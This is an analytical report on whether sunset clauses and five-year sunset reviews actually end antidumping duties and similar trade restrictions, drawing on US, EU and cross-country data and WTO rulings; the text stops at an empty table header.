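# Whether sunset clauses and sunset reviews end restrictive measures

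## Sunset clauses, sunset reviews and what counts as ending a measure

A sunset clause is a provision that ends a government measure on a set date unless a named body acts to continue it. For example, the US ban on certain assault weapons, enacted in 1994 with a ten-year term, expired because Congress did not extend it. Restrictive measures are rules that limit what people, firms or states may trade, own or do, such as import duties, sanctions and licence requirements. Many of them have sunset clauses. Anyone subject to such a measure needs to know whether it will end on the set date or be renewed.

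Renewal often depends on a sunset review (an "expiry review" in the EU), a scheduled inquiry that decides whether a measure continues past its end date. The standard case is the antidumping duty, an extra duty on imports that are sold below their normal value and injure a domestic industry. According to *Sunset Reviews*, a short guide from the US International Trade Commission (USITC), a US antidumping duty must end after five years unless the Department of Commerce finds that dumping would probably continue or recur and the Commission finds the same about injury. If either finding is negative, Commerce must formally end, or "revoke", the duty.

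A fixed cap is stricter than a sunset clause because it sets a maximum life that nobody has the power to extend under the same rule. Under a sunset clause, a measure continues only if an agency, legislature, council or president renews it, and somebody can lobby that body to do so. Safeguards, which are temporary restrictions against a surge of imports, have a fixed cap. The *Agreement on Safeguards*, a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty, allows them to last four years at first and eight in total, with up to two more for developing countries. Official usage blurs the distinction, since the WTO has itself used the phrase "sunset clause" for these time limits.

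### Why the default matters

A permanent law and a temporary one can contain the same restrictions and differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. Adler and Wilkerson (2013), in *Agenda Scarcity, Problem Solving, and Temporary Legislation*, describe this as a difference in reversion points: without further action, a permanent law stays in force, while a temporary law expires and leaves no policy in its place. A sunset clause therefore shifts the burden of winning a vote from those who want to end the rule to those who want to keep it.

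That burden is heavy because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) recounts a debate in the first US Congress over whether a law taxing imports should have an end date. Some members thought the date unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that without an end date, the president or a single house could block the repeal.

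A sunset clause can sharply reduce a tariff's chance of survival even when politicians' views don't change. Suppose two chambers must both agree to repeal or renew a tariff, and each independently has an even chance of favouring it when the question comes up. A permanent tariff ends only if both chambers oppose it, so it survives three times out of four. A tariff with a sunset clause continues only if both chambers support it, so it survives one time out of four. The difference arises when the chambers split, which keeps a permanent tariff in place but lets one with a sunset clause expire.

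The calculation treats each vote as a separate event, though, and legislators look ahead. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2010) models what happens when they do. Two players repeatedly choose between two policies while circumstances shift their preferences at random. Changing the current policy takes both votes, and whatever they adopt becomes the default for the next round. Before agreeing to a change, a player weighs today's gain against a worse bargaining position tomorrow, because the other player can veto a return to the old policy. For this reason, a legislator might refuse to suspend a tariff during a shortage. Such caution makes the players disagree more often than their actual preferences would suggest, and if they are patient enough, they can reach complete gridlock.

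An automatic sunset fixes the default in advance, so each vote concerns only the present. Dziuda and Loeper show that this improves overall welfare under fairly mild conditions. Policy fits circumstances better, but restrictions don't necessarily tend to end, because if both players still want the tariff, they keep renewing it.

The strength of the default argument depends on how hard renewal is. A legislature has to find floor time and a majority, while an agency running a sunset review has to reach a finding, which may take a lot of paperwork but doesn't require a majority vote in a legislature. Under the antidumping provisions of the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, the duty may also stay in force while the review is pending, so delay helps the side that wants to keep it. Termination is still the formal default, but a much weaker one than in the two-chamber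 example.

The other reason is that a temporary measure can create its own supporters. Eyal-Cohen (2021), in *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, traced a large public subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary problem and grew until it was very difficult to repeal. A protective duty probably has a similar effect on the firms it shelters, which have five years to get used to higher prices before anyone asks whether they still need the duty. This applies whether the legislature made the law temporary to get a bargain through or to re-examine the evidence later.

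### Lapse, continuation and replacement

When a measure reaches its end date, it lapses, continues for a further term, or is replaced. It lapses if it ends and nothing equivalent takes its place. It is replaced if it ends in law but another instrument restricts much the same thing.

Replacement is easy to miss because the statute book shows that the old measure ended. It may also be the usual way policies end. According to *The Dynamics of Policy Change*, an article in *Policy Sciences*, most policy terminations lead to policy succession, in which a new policy takes the old one's place. Even legal limits that look strict can allow replacement. The Agreement on Safeguards bars a government from promptly putting a new safeguard on the same product, but it does not govern measures taken under other WTO provisions. A government whose safeguard has reached the cap can still open an antidumping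 case against the same goods, provided it can establish dumping and injury.

In an invented example, a country puts a 20% tariff on imported bicycles in 2000, with a five-year sunset clause. In 2005 the trade ministry renews it. In 2010 the ministry lets it expire, and three months later introduces import licences that hold bicycle imports at roughly their old level. The licences have no end date and are still in force.

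A lawyer can say the sunset clause worked, because the tariff ended on a scheduled date. Somebody who checks only whether it ended on its original date will say the clause failed, because the tariff ran for twice its first term. A foreign bicycle maker will also say it failed, and with better reason, because the tariff's end in 2010 made no difference to its sales. In the terms used here, there was one continuation and one replacement, but no lapse. Yet a database of tariffs would probably record a removal in 2010.

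Deciding whether a measure has lapsed or been replaced takes judgement. Greenwood (1997), in *The succession of policy termination*, argued that researchers had made so little use of the idea of termination partly because it is hard to tell from succession. If the ministry had waited four years before bringing in licences, or had replaced the 20% tariff with a 3% one, reasonable people would disagree about how to classify the result. A sensible test is whether, after the sunset date, the affected firm or state can do substantially what the measure had stopped it from doing.

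A true lapse does not necessarily restore the old situation either. Fagan (2013) argues in *After the sunset* that a temporary law can still influence how people comply and how organisations behave after it expires. Bicycle shops that found domestic suppliers during the tariff years may well stay with them. This still counts as a lapse because no rule restricts anyone any longer, but an exporter hoping to recover its old customers may see little improvement.

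### Counting the endings

Even when outcomes are classified correctly, the share of measures that end depends on which measures are counted. In many systems, a measure gets a review only if someone asks for one. If the protected industry has shut down or lost interest, nobody asks, and the duty expires without a review. A count of completed reviews leaves out these endings.

The European Union's figures for 2024 make the gap easy to see. According to the European Commission's *43rd Annual Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2025), eleven expiry reviews concluded that year, every one with the duty confirmed, while two antidumping measures expired automatically. Counting reviews gives a removal rate of zero. Adding the two automatic expiries gives two out of thirteen, or about 15%. (Even that is rough, since a review can finish in a later year than the end date that prompted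 it.)

Repeated renewals also distort counts of reviews, because a measure renewed three times appears three times, while one that ends at its first review appears once. *Global value chains and the removal of trade protection* (Bown, Erbahar and Zanardi, 2021) gives an example from its dataset, which includes every duty due to expire, whether or not it was reviewed. The United States imposed antidumping duties on brass sheet from Japan and the Netherlands in 1988. The duty on Dutch brass sheet ended in 2000. The Japanese duty came up for review at the same time and then twice more, and the United States extended it each time. The dataset therefore has one entry for the Netherlands and three for Japan.

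In this small sample, one of the four end dates ended a duty (25%), and one of the two duties was eventually removed (50%). Both figures are correct, but the first is a rate per review and the second is the share of measures that ever end. Mistaking the first for the second makes restrictions look more permanent than they are, and the reverse mistake overstates the chance that a measure will be removed on its next end date.

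### How long a renewable measure lasts

The rate per end date is the useful one for working out how long a measure will last. Suppose end dates come every T years, and on each one the measure ends with probability p. Call the expected life L. Every measure lasts through its first term of T years. Then, with probability 1 − p, it survives and is back where it started, with another L years to be expected. So

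L = T + (1 − p)L,

and solving for L gives

**L = T/p.**

Suppose a duty is reviewed every five years and has a one-in-four chance of ending at each review. Its expected life is 5 ÷ 0.25, or twenty years, four times its five-year term. More than half of such duties would end by year fifteen, but about one in ten would still be in force after forty years. If the chance of ending at each review were one half, roughly the average removal rate that Bown and colleagues report across ten importing economies, the expected life would be ten years.

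A fixed cap prevents a measure from being extended indefinitely. A measure with a four-year term, one possible four-year extension and the same one-in-four chance of ending at the first date has an expected life of seven years, compared with sixteen without the cap.

The formula makes the strong assumption that p is the same for every measure and at every review. If half of all duties have weak support and a 50% chance of ending at each review, while the other half have determined industries behind them and a 10% chance, then 30% of duties end at the first review. T/p with that figure predicts an average life of about seventeen years. The true average is thirty, because the weakly supported duties last ten years on average and the others fifty. At the second review the removal rate falls to about 24%, because more of the weakly supported duties have already ended, although no individual duty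 has become harder to remove. Calculating p from every review until the last duty ended would give the right average, but real datasets stop long before that.

It also matters whether p is the chance that the duty ends or the chance that the restriction ends. If half of the endings in the twenty-year example were replacements, and the replacements ran on the same five-year cycle, the chance of the restriction lapsing at each date would be one in eight. The duty would still last twenty years on average, but the restriction would last forty.

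### When an end date is credible

An end date is credible when an affected state or firm has good reason to plan on it. According to *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* (2015), an article in the *Iowa Law Review*, whether sophisticated actors expect a renewal matters as much as whether it happens. A state under a restriction can wait for the date, do what the restricting government wants, or build an alternative that makes the restriction irrelevant. The sensible choice depends heavily on p.

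Suppose a restriction costs a state $10 million a year, and the state could end the loss at once by building a substitute for $120 million. Ignoring interest, if the restriction is certain to lapse in five years, waiting costs $50 million and building would waste money. If there is a one in four chance of a lapse every five years, waiting costs $200 million on average and the state should build. The two options cost the same on average when that chance is about 42%. So an expiry date can discourage building even if the lapse is uncertain, but only if a lapse is reasonably likely. A state that builds because it doubted the date will probably keep the substitute even if the restriction lapses on time.

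A state under a restriction benefits from complying only if compliance makes the restriction more likely to end, or end sooner. It gains nothing by complying if the renewing body will renew the measure regardless, and if the measure is certain to lapse, the state may as well wait.

The length of the term matters too. Gersen argues that opponents of a law with a short term have little reason to seek early repeal, since blocking renewal takes less effort, while interested parties may treat a law that expires in ten years as permanent. The renewal procedure also matters, according to work on US state sunset laws. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, by Jones and Quandt, concludes that sunsets work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice, and that otherwise the dates become symbolic.

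A compute tier is a group of countries given the same level of access to advanced AI chips under export rules. The United States adopted this approach in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. If a tier had an end date, a country with restricted access would have to decide whether to wait for that date, meet the conditions for better access, or spend heavily on other suppliers and chips of its own.

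## Five-year reviews of antidumping duties in the United States

The United States has reviewed hundreds of import duties under one sunset rule and published the results, so its record is a good first test of whether scheduled end dates end restrictions. Before the rule took effect in 1995, nobody had to check whether an old antidumping duty still served a purpose, and at the end of 1994 the country was still applying 32 antidumping measures from before 1980. That figure comes from the economist Michael Moore, as cited in a 2005 briefing from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade.

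The five-year rule comes from Article 11.3 of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement, which lets a duty continue only if the authorities determine that expiry would be "likely to lead to continuation or recurrence of dumping and injury". Congress wrote this test into section 751(c) of the Tariff Act of 1930 and also applied it to countervailing duties, which offset foreign subsidies. The United States imposes each duty through an "order", which normally covers one product from one country, and the official statistics count orders.

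The decision in a five-year review usually comes in the sixth year, because Commerce only has to open the review 30 days before the fifth anniversary. The Cato briefing suggests that this delay breaches the treaty, but the complaint looks weak, because the treaty lets a duty stay in force during a review that began on time. If the order stays in force after the review, the next five years run from the date of the Commission's decision, so the delay adds up over several reviews.

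### From notice to decision

Commerce starts each review with a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. Under the current regulation, eCFR's *Sunset reviews under section 751(c) of the Act*, a US producer that wants to keep the duty has 15 days to give notice that it will take part. If no producer does, Commerce revokes the order within 90 days of starting the review, without examining whether dumping would resume.

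If a US producer responds, the foreign exporters have to decide whether to contest the duty, and they must meet a much stricter requirement. One complete response from a US party is normally enough to show domestic interest, but Commerce normally wants complete responses from foreign companies that account for more than half of the product's exports to the United States over the previous five years. An exporter shut out of the market by the duty adds nothing to that total. When the foreign response falls short, Commerce runs an expedited review and decides within 120 days on the facts available. When both sides respond adequately, it runs a full review, which normally takes up to 240 days.

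Even in a full review, Commerce almost always relies on dumping margins from its earlier decisions instead of investigating afresh. It normally verifies the evidence only when its preliminary finding favours ending the duty, so a finding that would keep the duty in place gets less checking.

The Commission makes its own finding on injury and decides separately from Commerce whether to conduct an expedited or a full review. A full review includes questionnaires and a public hearing. In an expedited review, the commissioners generally rely on their earlier decisions, responses to the opening notice, data collected by their staff and information from Commerce.

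On 1 April 2026 the Commission opened a review of the orders on Chinese steel strand used to reinforce concrete (USITC, *Prestressed Concrete Steel Wire Strand From China; Institution of Five-Year Reviews*, 2026). In July the three commissioners who took part agreed that the US producers had responded adequately and the Chinese side had not. Two voted to expedite the review, while the third, David Johanson, still wanted a full one. On 28 October the Commission voted unanimously (USITC 2026) to keep both the antidumping and the countervailing duty order, which had already stayed in place after two earlier reviews.

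### What happened to the orders up to 2008

The most complete early record is USITC's *Five-Year (“Sunset”) Review Status* (2008), a one-page table showing the status of reviews as of 8 September 2008. It separates "transition" orders, which were already in force when the WTO began in January 1995, from newer ones. The figures below are from that table, regrouped by outcome.

| Outcome | Transition orders, first round (opened 1998–99) | Transition orders, second round (opened 2004–06) | Newer orders (opened 2000–08) |
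|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviews opened | 309 | 151 | 225 |
| Ended: no US producer responded | 76 | 26 | 24 |
| Ended: Commission vote, expedited review | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Ended: Commission vote, full review | 64 | 39 | 37 |
| Ended: other Commerce decision | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Continued | 163 | 81 | 141 |
| Pending, or suspended or terminated without a ruling | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| Share of decided reviews that ended the order | 47% | 46% | 33% |

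In the first round, 146 orders ended and 163 continued. That's a respectable result for a sunset clause, particularly one that applied to duties that had been in place for decades. But more than half of the 146 orders ended without any judgement about dumping or injury, because nobody in the United States wanted the duty enough to send a letter supporting it.

The removal rate was lower for newer orders, at 33%, and nearly all of the difference came from orders that no US producer defended. These made up 25% of decided reviews in the first round and 11% among newer orders. The share that ended despite a US producer's opposition barely changed, from 23% in the first round to 21% among newer orders. So the agencies did not become much tougher; the first round removed a backlog of duties that producers no longer supported, which left fewer of them for later reviews.

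The Commission usually reviews orders on the same product together, so a single decision can cover, for example, orders on the same kind of steel from ten countries. This makes the figures less reliable than they look. The table therefore also gives figures by product group, counting a group as ended only if every order in it ended. On that basis, the removal rate in the second round falls from 46% to 30%. Either some large groups ended together or the Commission removed the duty for some countries and kept it for others, but the table doesn't show which. An exporter would care about the order on its own country, but a US buyer might find that a "removed" duty still applied to most of its potential suppliers.

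### What changes when exporters take part

An exporter that doesn't respond to a review can expect the order to stay in place almost every time. Across all three columns, the Commission ended only 5 of the 118 orders (about 4%) that it decided in expedited reviews, compared with 140 of 412 (34%) in full reviews.

Thirty percentage points is more likely to be an upper limit on how much exporters' participation raises the chance of revocation than a good estimate. Exporters have to pay lawyers and answer long questionnaires, so they mostly take part when they still care about the US market and think they can win. The cases in which they didn't take part would probably have gone worse for them even with a full hearing. Separating the effect of participation from the strength of the case would need a statistical model of individual decisions. Moore analyzed these decisions econometrically in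 *An Econometric Analysis of U.S. Antidumping Sunset Review Decisions* (2006).

Still, some of the gap is surely real. In an expedited review the Commission hears from only one organised side, and the facts available are largely its own past findings that imports caused injury. Commissioners are unlikely to reverse themselves often on that record.

### Cato's count

Daniel Ikenson's Cato briefing counted 335 antidumping decisions between July 1998 and May 2005. In 80 of them, no US producer defended the order, so it ended. In all of the other 255, Commerce found that dumping was likely to continue or recur. The Commission then found injury likely in 194 of these cases, so 61 orders ended, slightly less than a quarter of those contested.

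One source reports that less than a quarter of duties ended and another that nearly half did, mostly because they use different denominators. Cato's headline rate leaves out the 80 undefended orders. With those included, 141 of the 335 orders ended, which is 42%. The Commission's table, with its three columns added together, gives 283 endings in 668 decided reviews, also 42%. If the undefended orders are left out of both, the rates are 24% for Cato and 29% for the Commission's table. The table covers three more years and includes countervailing duties, which could easily account for the remaining difference.

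The Commission's table also lists eight negative findings by Commerce, three of them in the first round, which falls within Cato's period. Those three may have been countervailing cases, since Cato counted only antidumping orders. Eight negative findings in about ten years are still little evidence that Commerce acts as a check on old duties.

The 42% rate is how often the rule ended a duty. The lower rate is a better planning figure for a foreign steelmaker facing a well-organised US industry, because its rivals there will send the letter.

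### Why the test favours continuation

In a sunset review, the agencies must judge what would happen without the duty, but they can only observe what happens with it. Commerce addressed this problem in an April 1998 policy bulletin, which the Cato briefing describes. Commerce normally finds renewed dumping likely in three situations: exporters kept dumping by more than a trivial 0.5%, they stopped shipping altogether, or they stopped dumping and their shipments fell significantly. It normally finds renewed dumping unlikely only if exporters stopped dumping and sold at least as much as before.

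That last condition is hard to meet because an exporter usually has to raise its US price to stop dumping, and customers usually buy less at a higher price. Cato calls the required combination a violation of the normal demand curve. This slightly overstates the point, since Commerce also looks at market share, and a growing market can absorb more goods at higher prices, though an exporter can't make its market grow.

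The way the United States collects antidumping duties makes it harder for exporters to get them removed. Importers pay a deposit when the goods arrive and learn the final rate later, often after a year or more. A company that deposited 10% can receive a bill for another 10%, plus interest. Cautious importers may therefore stop buying from an affected exporter whatever price it offers, and the fall in sales then counts as evidence in the five-year review that the exporter can't compete without dumping.

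Commerce's test normally treats an exporter's departure from the US market as enough to decide that it would dump again if the duty ended, though the departure is only some evidence of this. The test is reasonable in part, because a duty is supposed to stop dumping. The absence of dumping while it is in force therefore proves very little, and an exporter that left as soon as it had to charge a fair price may well have depended on unfair ones. But exporters with no intention of dumping also leave. Suppose half of all exporters under steep duties would dump again if the duties ended, and 90% of those stop selling to the United States while the duties last, as do 60% of the others. An exporter's departure then raises the probability that it would dump again from 50% to only 60%.

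The Commission has more room for judgement, and its decisions account for nearly all the contested reviews that ended duties. But it too has to predict what would happen if duties ended. In April 2005 it voted four to two to keep duties on hot-rolled steel from Brazil, Japan and Russia, which dated from 1999. The US steel industry was in serious trouble when the duties began. By 2004, steel companies had merged, shed many of their pension and healthcare costs, and earned record profits, while their customers complained of shortages.

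Both groups of commissioners accepted these facts. The majority thought that 2004 was an exceptional year and that foreign mills with spare capacity would return to the US market at low prices. It conceded that the industry was not weak but called it "susceptible" to injury. The dissenters thought that the industry had changed permanently and that US prices were no longer high enough relative to prices elsewhere to attract a surge in imports. The majority's reasoning makes it hard to say what evidence would show that an industry can manage without protection, since a bad year shows that it needs help and even a record year may not last.

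Steel users affected by those shortages had little standing in the decision. GAO's *Antidumping and Countervailing Duties* (2022), a study by Congress's auditors, reports that the law does not provide for the Commission to weigh the cost of duties to downstream buyers when it determines injury. Industrial users may submit comments, and the Commission may use what they know about the market, but it has no mandate to consider whether the duty does more harm than good.

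Cato proposed ending every duty after five years and letting producers apply for a new one immediately. During the first year, a preliminary finding of injury by the Commission, within 45 days, would restore the old duty at the old rate. This would shift the burden of proof to the industry, which would have to show injury or a threat of it under the ordinary standard for new cases. It would do less to help exporters plan investments such as new factories, because a duty could return within about six weeks.

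### What the WTO required

Japan, Argentina and Mexico challenged US sunset reviews at the WTO. They won several points of principle, but none of the rulings replaced the test that Commerce applied.

Japan's case concerned corrosion-resistant steel. In 2003 the Appellate Body, which heard appeals on points of WTO law, held that "likely" means probable, not just possible, and that an authority must reach a reasoned conclusion on adequate evidence. But it found that Article 11.3 requires no particular method, so a government does not have to calculate a new dumping margin in a sunset review. If it relies on a margin, that margin must comply with the treaty. Japan argued that Commerce's did not, because the department had ignored sales above normal value. The Appellate Body lacked the factual findings to settle that question, so the review stood, but it ruled that governments could challenge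 the policy bulletin itself.

Argentina challenged the bulletin in a dispute over oil country tubular goods, the steel pipes that line oil and gas wells. A panel found the bulletin inconsistent with Article 11.3. In November 2004 the Appellate Body agreed that the bulletin could be challenged but reversed the finding against it, because the panel had not adequately analysed how Commerce used it. A long run of affirmative decisions was not enough to show that Commerce treated the bulletin's three situations as conclusive.

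Argentina did win its challenge to the US rules on "waivers". Under those rules, if an exporter declined to take part or failed to respond properly, Commerce had to find that this exporter would probably dump again. The Appellate Body held that a government can't reach a reasoned conclusion by assuming it. Commerce then dropped the rule that treated silence as a waiver. An exporter can still waive its part in the Commerce review, but the current regulation requires it to sign a statement that it is likely to dump if the order ends, so Commerce relies on that statement instead of an assumption.

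Mexico's case, decided in 2005, involved the same kind of pipe. The panel faulted Commerce for relying on the fall in imports without considering the Mexican exporters' evidence about why imports had fallen. The Appellate Body again declined to strike down the bulletin as such. It also held that Article 11.3 does not require a government to prove separately that the likely dumping would cause the likely injury. The decision left open how much weight an authority can give to low imports before its prediction becomes a presumption.

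The WTO could tell the United States to redo a defective finding, but Commerce could then reach the same result, as it did for Argentina. The duties in all three disputes ended in the next round of ordinary reviews, in 2006 and 2007, when the Commission found that injury was no longer likely.

### The record since 2023

Orders that producers defend have since very rarely ended. In 2023 the Commission completed 116 reviews, and 115 orders continued, according to ST&R's *Trade Enforcement Efforts Saw Mixed Results in 2023*, a summary by a trade law firm. USITC's *Year in Trade, 2024* reports that the Commission completed 78 reviews in 2024 without a negative vote. Another six reviews stopped before the Commission reached a decision, probably in most cases because no producer defended the order.

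If those six count as endings, the removal rate for 2024 was about 7%. At that rate, the average life of an order under the formula T/p would be seventy years, compared with about fifteen at the rate for newer orders up to 2008. One year of data is too little to support such a forecast, but the decline in the removal rate is clear enough. Commerce issued 52 new antidumping and countervailing orders in 2024, adding to the stock of duties, which GAO put at 657 in March 2022, much faster than reviews reduced it.

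A tally of 21 Commission decisions between February 2025 and November 2026, covering 67 orders, contains no revocations. The 2025 cases all concerned Chinese goods. The Commission kept the duties on steel racks (USITC, 2025) and, according to other USITC releases, on trailer wheels in February, file cabinets in May, and wire rod and thermal paper in December. The 2026 cases in USITC releases from May, August, September, October and November covered goods including citric acid, solar panels, mattresses and steel nails. The tally also includes the cases from the autumn on Chinese strand, steel grating, sawblades and trailer chassis, USITC notices on electrical steel and plastic film, a release on an industrial alcohol, and the decision reported in Woodworking Network's *Trade commission to keep existing duties on Chinese wood mouldings and millwork* (2026).

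The tally covers only some of the Commission's decisions in those two years and leaves out every order that Commerce revoked because no US producer responded, so the true removal rate was above zero. It does show that removal has become unlikely once a producer asks to keep its duty.

The age of the orders can't explain this, because at least seven of the 21 decisions, covering 21 orders, were first reviews, and the Commission continued all of those too. Some of the 2026 decisions did involve older duties with determined industries behind them, as one might expect of duties that survive several reviews. The duty on Japanese steel strand, for example, dates from 1978 and has now survived six reviews.

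A better explanation is that exporters have stopped taking part. At least 13 of the 21 decisions followed expedited reviews, the type in which the Commission had ended only 4% of orders up to 2008. Seventeen of the 21 covered at least one order on Chinese goods, which can carry very high duties. In a recent review of Chinese ceramic tile, Commerce found that dumping was likely to recur at margins of up to 356%, according to ST&R's *AD/CVD News*. An exporter facing a rate like that probably has no US sales left to defend and little reason to hire a lawyer. Its absence makes it easier to continue the duty. This explanation is an inference from the pattern of cases, and other things have changed since 2008, including the politics of trade with China.

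### What happens to imports afterwards

Chen and Steinbach (2025), in *The Enforcement and Revocation Dynamics of Five-Year Reviews in Agricultural Trade*, examined whether trade recovers after an exporter wins a review. They matched US sunset decisions on food and farm products to monthly import data from 1998 to 2019. They then compared products and countries under duties with those without them, controlling for shocks that hit a whole product or a whole trading partner.

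The decision to continue or revoke a duty had no clear effect on the value or quantity of imports from the countries concerned. Imports also showed no distinct break between the year before each decision and the year after. One possible explanation is that revocation may not draw exporters back immediately, because re-entering a market costs money. A company that has lost its US distributors, for example, has to find new ones.

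The results change when the analysis accounts for the size of the duty. Removing a duty is then associated with a 16% rise in the value of imports from the affected exporters and a 34% rise in their quantity. When a review continued a duty at a higher rate, imports fell by 0.8% in value and 2.3% in quantity. The change in results makes sense if many revoked duties were too small to affect imports much and a few were large.

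The exact numbers should be treated with some caution. If value rises by 16% and quantity by 34%, the average price should fall by about 13%, but the paper's separate estimate is a fall of about 30%. The analysis also pools all agricultural products, so it could miss large differences in recovery between them. One year may also be too short to rebuild a business that a duty has kept out of the market for five years or more.

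## Five-year reviews of antidumping duties across countries

The US record begins when the five-year rule took effect, so we can't tell from it how long the same duties would have lasted without the rule. *Anti-Dumping Sunset Reviews* (de Melo, Cadot and Tumurchudur, 2007) provides better evidence by comparing many countries before and after the 1995 WTO agreement, using data on antidumping measures from 1979 to 2005.

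### Whether the 1995 rule shortened duties

The estimated chance that a government would revoke a measure at five years rose from 0–2% before the agreement to 45% after it.

That is a huge jump, but it doesn't by itself show that duties became shorter on average. Governments could always end a duty in year three or year eight, and a rule that merely moved those endings to year five would produce the same jump without shortening the average duty. The three economists therefore also ran a survival analysis, which estimates how long measures last, and found that those covered by the agreement were shorter-lived on average.

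A further test, using difference-in-differences, casts doubt on how much of this the rule itself caused. The method subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group a rule covers, so that a general drift towards shorter duties is not counted as an effect of the rule. From this, de Melo and colleagues concluded that governments had complied at least partly by choice. Much of the adjustment also came from small and new users of antidumping duties, not from the large, traditional ones.

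Exporters benefit from a shorter duty whether or not the treaty forced it, but the cause matters for prediction because a government that removes duties by choice can stop doing so. It also matters which countries adjusted, because a country that had only just started to impose antidumping duties had few old duties and few firms that relied on them, and so could easily accept a five-year limit. The 45% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for an exporter facing a duty from a country that has long used them.

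Bown and colleagues note that the United States, unlike the other countries they studied, had no compulsory review before the WTO rule, so the rule brought a large stock of old US duties up for expiry at once. Of the 118 US duties they analysed from 2000 and 2001, 36% ended. They think the duty on Dutch brass sheet, for example, would probably have stayed in place without the new rule. The rule therefore ended some old duties, but it did much less to shorten the life of duties that a US industry still wanted.

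### Removal rates in ten economies

Bown and colleagues built the best available dataset for comparing countries. It covers Australia, Canada, the EU, the United States, Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Mexico and Turkey, which together accounted for 72% of the world's antidumping petitions between 1995 and 2013.

The dataset records 1,844 duties and 2,585 end dates from 1996 to 2013. The duty ended at half of those dates. About 69% of the duties went through at least one review, and the other 567 expired without one. Fewer than 5% ended before the five-year mark, so duties rarely ended except at an end date.

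The paper's main statistical results use a smaller sample of 1,184 of the end dates, in which the removal rate is only 37%. This sample starts in 2000 and excludes exporting countries without the necessary data on value added, as well as cases with missing information. The later start explains little of the lower rate, because the yearly removal rate in the full data still averaged 47% in the high-income economies and 49% in the emerging ones after 2000.

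Another filter, which tends to discard duties that ended quickly, probably matters more. The analysis compares end dates that share an importer, an exporter and an industry, so it drops any group with only one end date. For example, if Canada's only duty on Norwegian furniture expires after five years, the group has one end date and is dropped. If Canada renews the duty instead, the group gets a second end date five years later, and both stay in the sample.

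The numbers fit this explanation. Of the 1,401 end dates outside the smaller sample, 61% ended a duty. Duties that expired without any review make up 31% of the full dataset but only 18% of the smaller one. The full dataset is the better guide to how often end dates end duties.

The table below gives both rates. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's totals, using the rule that a duty expires if nobody opens a review.

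| Importing economy | End dates | Duty ended, full data | Duty ended, smaller sample | End dates without a review | Duty ended, reviews only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 686 | 33% | 30% | 12% | 24% |
| European Union | 348 | 67% | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| Canada | 252 | 57% | 47% | 15% | 49% |
| India | 329 | 62% | 50% | 36% | 40% |
| Turkey | 173 | 36% | 14% | 31% | 8% |
| All ten | 2,585 | 50% | 37% | 30% | 29% |

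The EU and Canada have similar removal rates, but for different reasons. Nearly three quarters of the EU's removals happened because no review took place, while nearly three quarters of Canada's followed a review. A separate count in *Shell Games and Fortune Tellers*, the Cato Institute briefing that also counted US decisions, supports the Canadian figure. It found that Canada revoked 40 of 85 orders (47%) in reviews that began between 1998 and 2004.

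The design of the review doesn't explain these differences well. Canadian reviews ended duties twice as often as US reviews, though both countries have one agency examine dumping and a separate body examine injury. EU reviews ended duties more than four times as often as Turkish reviews, though Turkey's procedures closely resemble the EU's. The test in Article 11.3 is the same everywhere, but it requires a prediction, which leaves each authority plenty of room to follow its own inclinations.

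Duties on Chinese goods were harder to remove. In the full data, they ended at 33% of their scheduled end dates, compared with 55% for duties on goods from everywhere else. In the smaller sample, the Chinese rate was 25%. Bown and colleagues still found a gap of 24 percentage points after allowing for the importing country's industry and the year, which suggests that more protected industries or less favourable years do not fully explain the difference.

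### Supply chains and the decision to remove a duty

Bown and colleagues built the dataset to test whether supply chains help end duties. An import duty can hurt firms in the country that imposes it if they supply the foreign manufacturer. For example, an Australian duty on Korean plastic may reduce sales for Australian firms that sell materials or services to Korean chemical plants. The importing country loses more by keeping the duty when more of the foreign product's content comes from its own firms.

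They measured how fast this domestic content grew in the four years before each end date. They gave more weight to products that companies mostly trade with their own foreign affiliates, since supply chains are probably more important there. The duty could discourage firms from building these links, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect, so they used growth in the exporting industry's sales to other markets to predict growth in domestic content. The fixed end dates also helped, because neither the government nor the protected industry had chosen when the decision would come up.

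In the high-income economies, a one-standard-deviation increase in this predicted growth raised the chance of removal by 9.3 percentage points, about a quarter of the average removal rate in the sample. Australia's 2008 decisions on one type of polyethylene fit the pattern. It ended the duty on Korean goods and kept the one on Thai goods, after Australian content had grown by 118% in Korea's chemical industry and 90% in Thailand's.

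They estimate that growth in domestic content led to the removal of antidumping duties on about 15% of the imports subject to them in high-income economies in 2007, but on almost none in 2001, when such content had barely grown. Few governments would have announced these removals as trade liberalisation, since each was a technical decision about a particular product.

When the sample includes only duties that went through a review, the result is statistically insignificant in the main specification and only marginally significant in a looser one. The smaller sample may explain this, but supply chains may also have their effect partly by discouraging the domestic industry from asking for a review. The weighting is also flawed because it applies US figures on trade within companies to every importing country.

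Bown and colleagues found no such effect in the emerging economies. They suggest this is because these countries were less involved in international supply chains or were still learning to use antidumping law. The effect appears in the data from 2011 onwards, but that subset has only 72 observations.

Other results suggest that ordinary politics influences the outcome of reviews. High-income economies were more likely to remove duties on partners in regional trade agreements and less likely to remove high duties. Industries with more workers were more likely to keep their protection, especially in emerging economies.

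In this dataset, a removal is the end of an antidumping duty, whether the duty lapsed or was replaced by other protection. Bown and colleagues found no significant relationship between removals and either changes in ordinary tariffs or new petitions for protection against the same goods from the same country. But the estimate for petitions in high-income economies is compatible with a difference of about thirty percentage points in either direction, so it is weak evidence about how often duties were replaced.

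Trade may stay low even after a duty has truly lapsed. Silberberger, Slany and colleagues found in *The Aftermath of Anti-Dumping* (2021) that, on average, trade between the two countries in the affected goods does not fully recover after revocation, though they couldn't rule out a slight recovery. Selection may explain some of this. A domestic industry has little reason to defend a duty against exporters who have already lost interest in its market, so the duties that expire most easily may be those whose removal would restore the least trade.

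### How long the duties last

These rates give a duty's expected life as T/p, where T is the length of a term and p is the chance that the duty ends at the end of each term. Bown and colleagues also report how long duties had actually lasted by the end of 2013.

| Importing economy | T/p, full data | T/p, smaller sample | Average life by end of 2013 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
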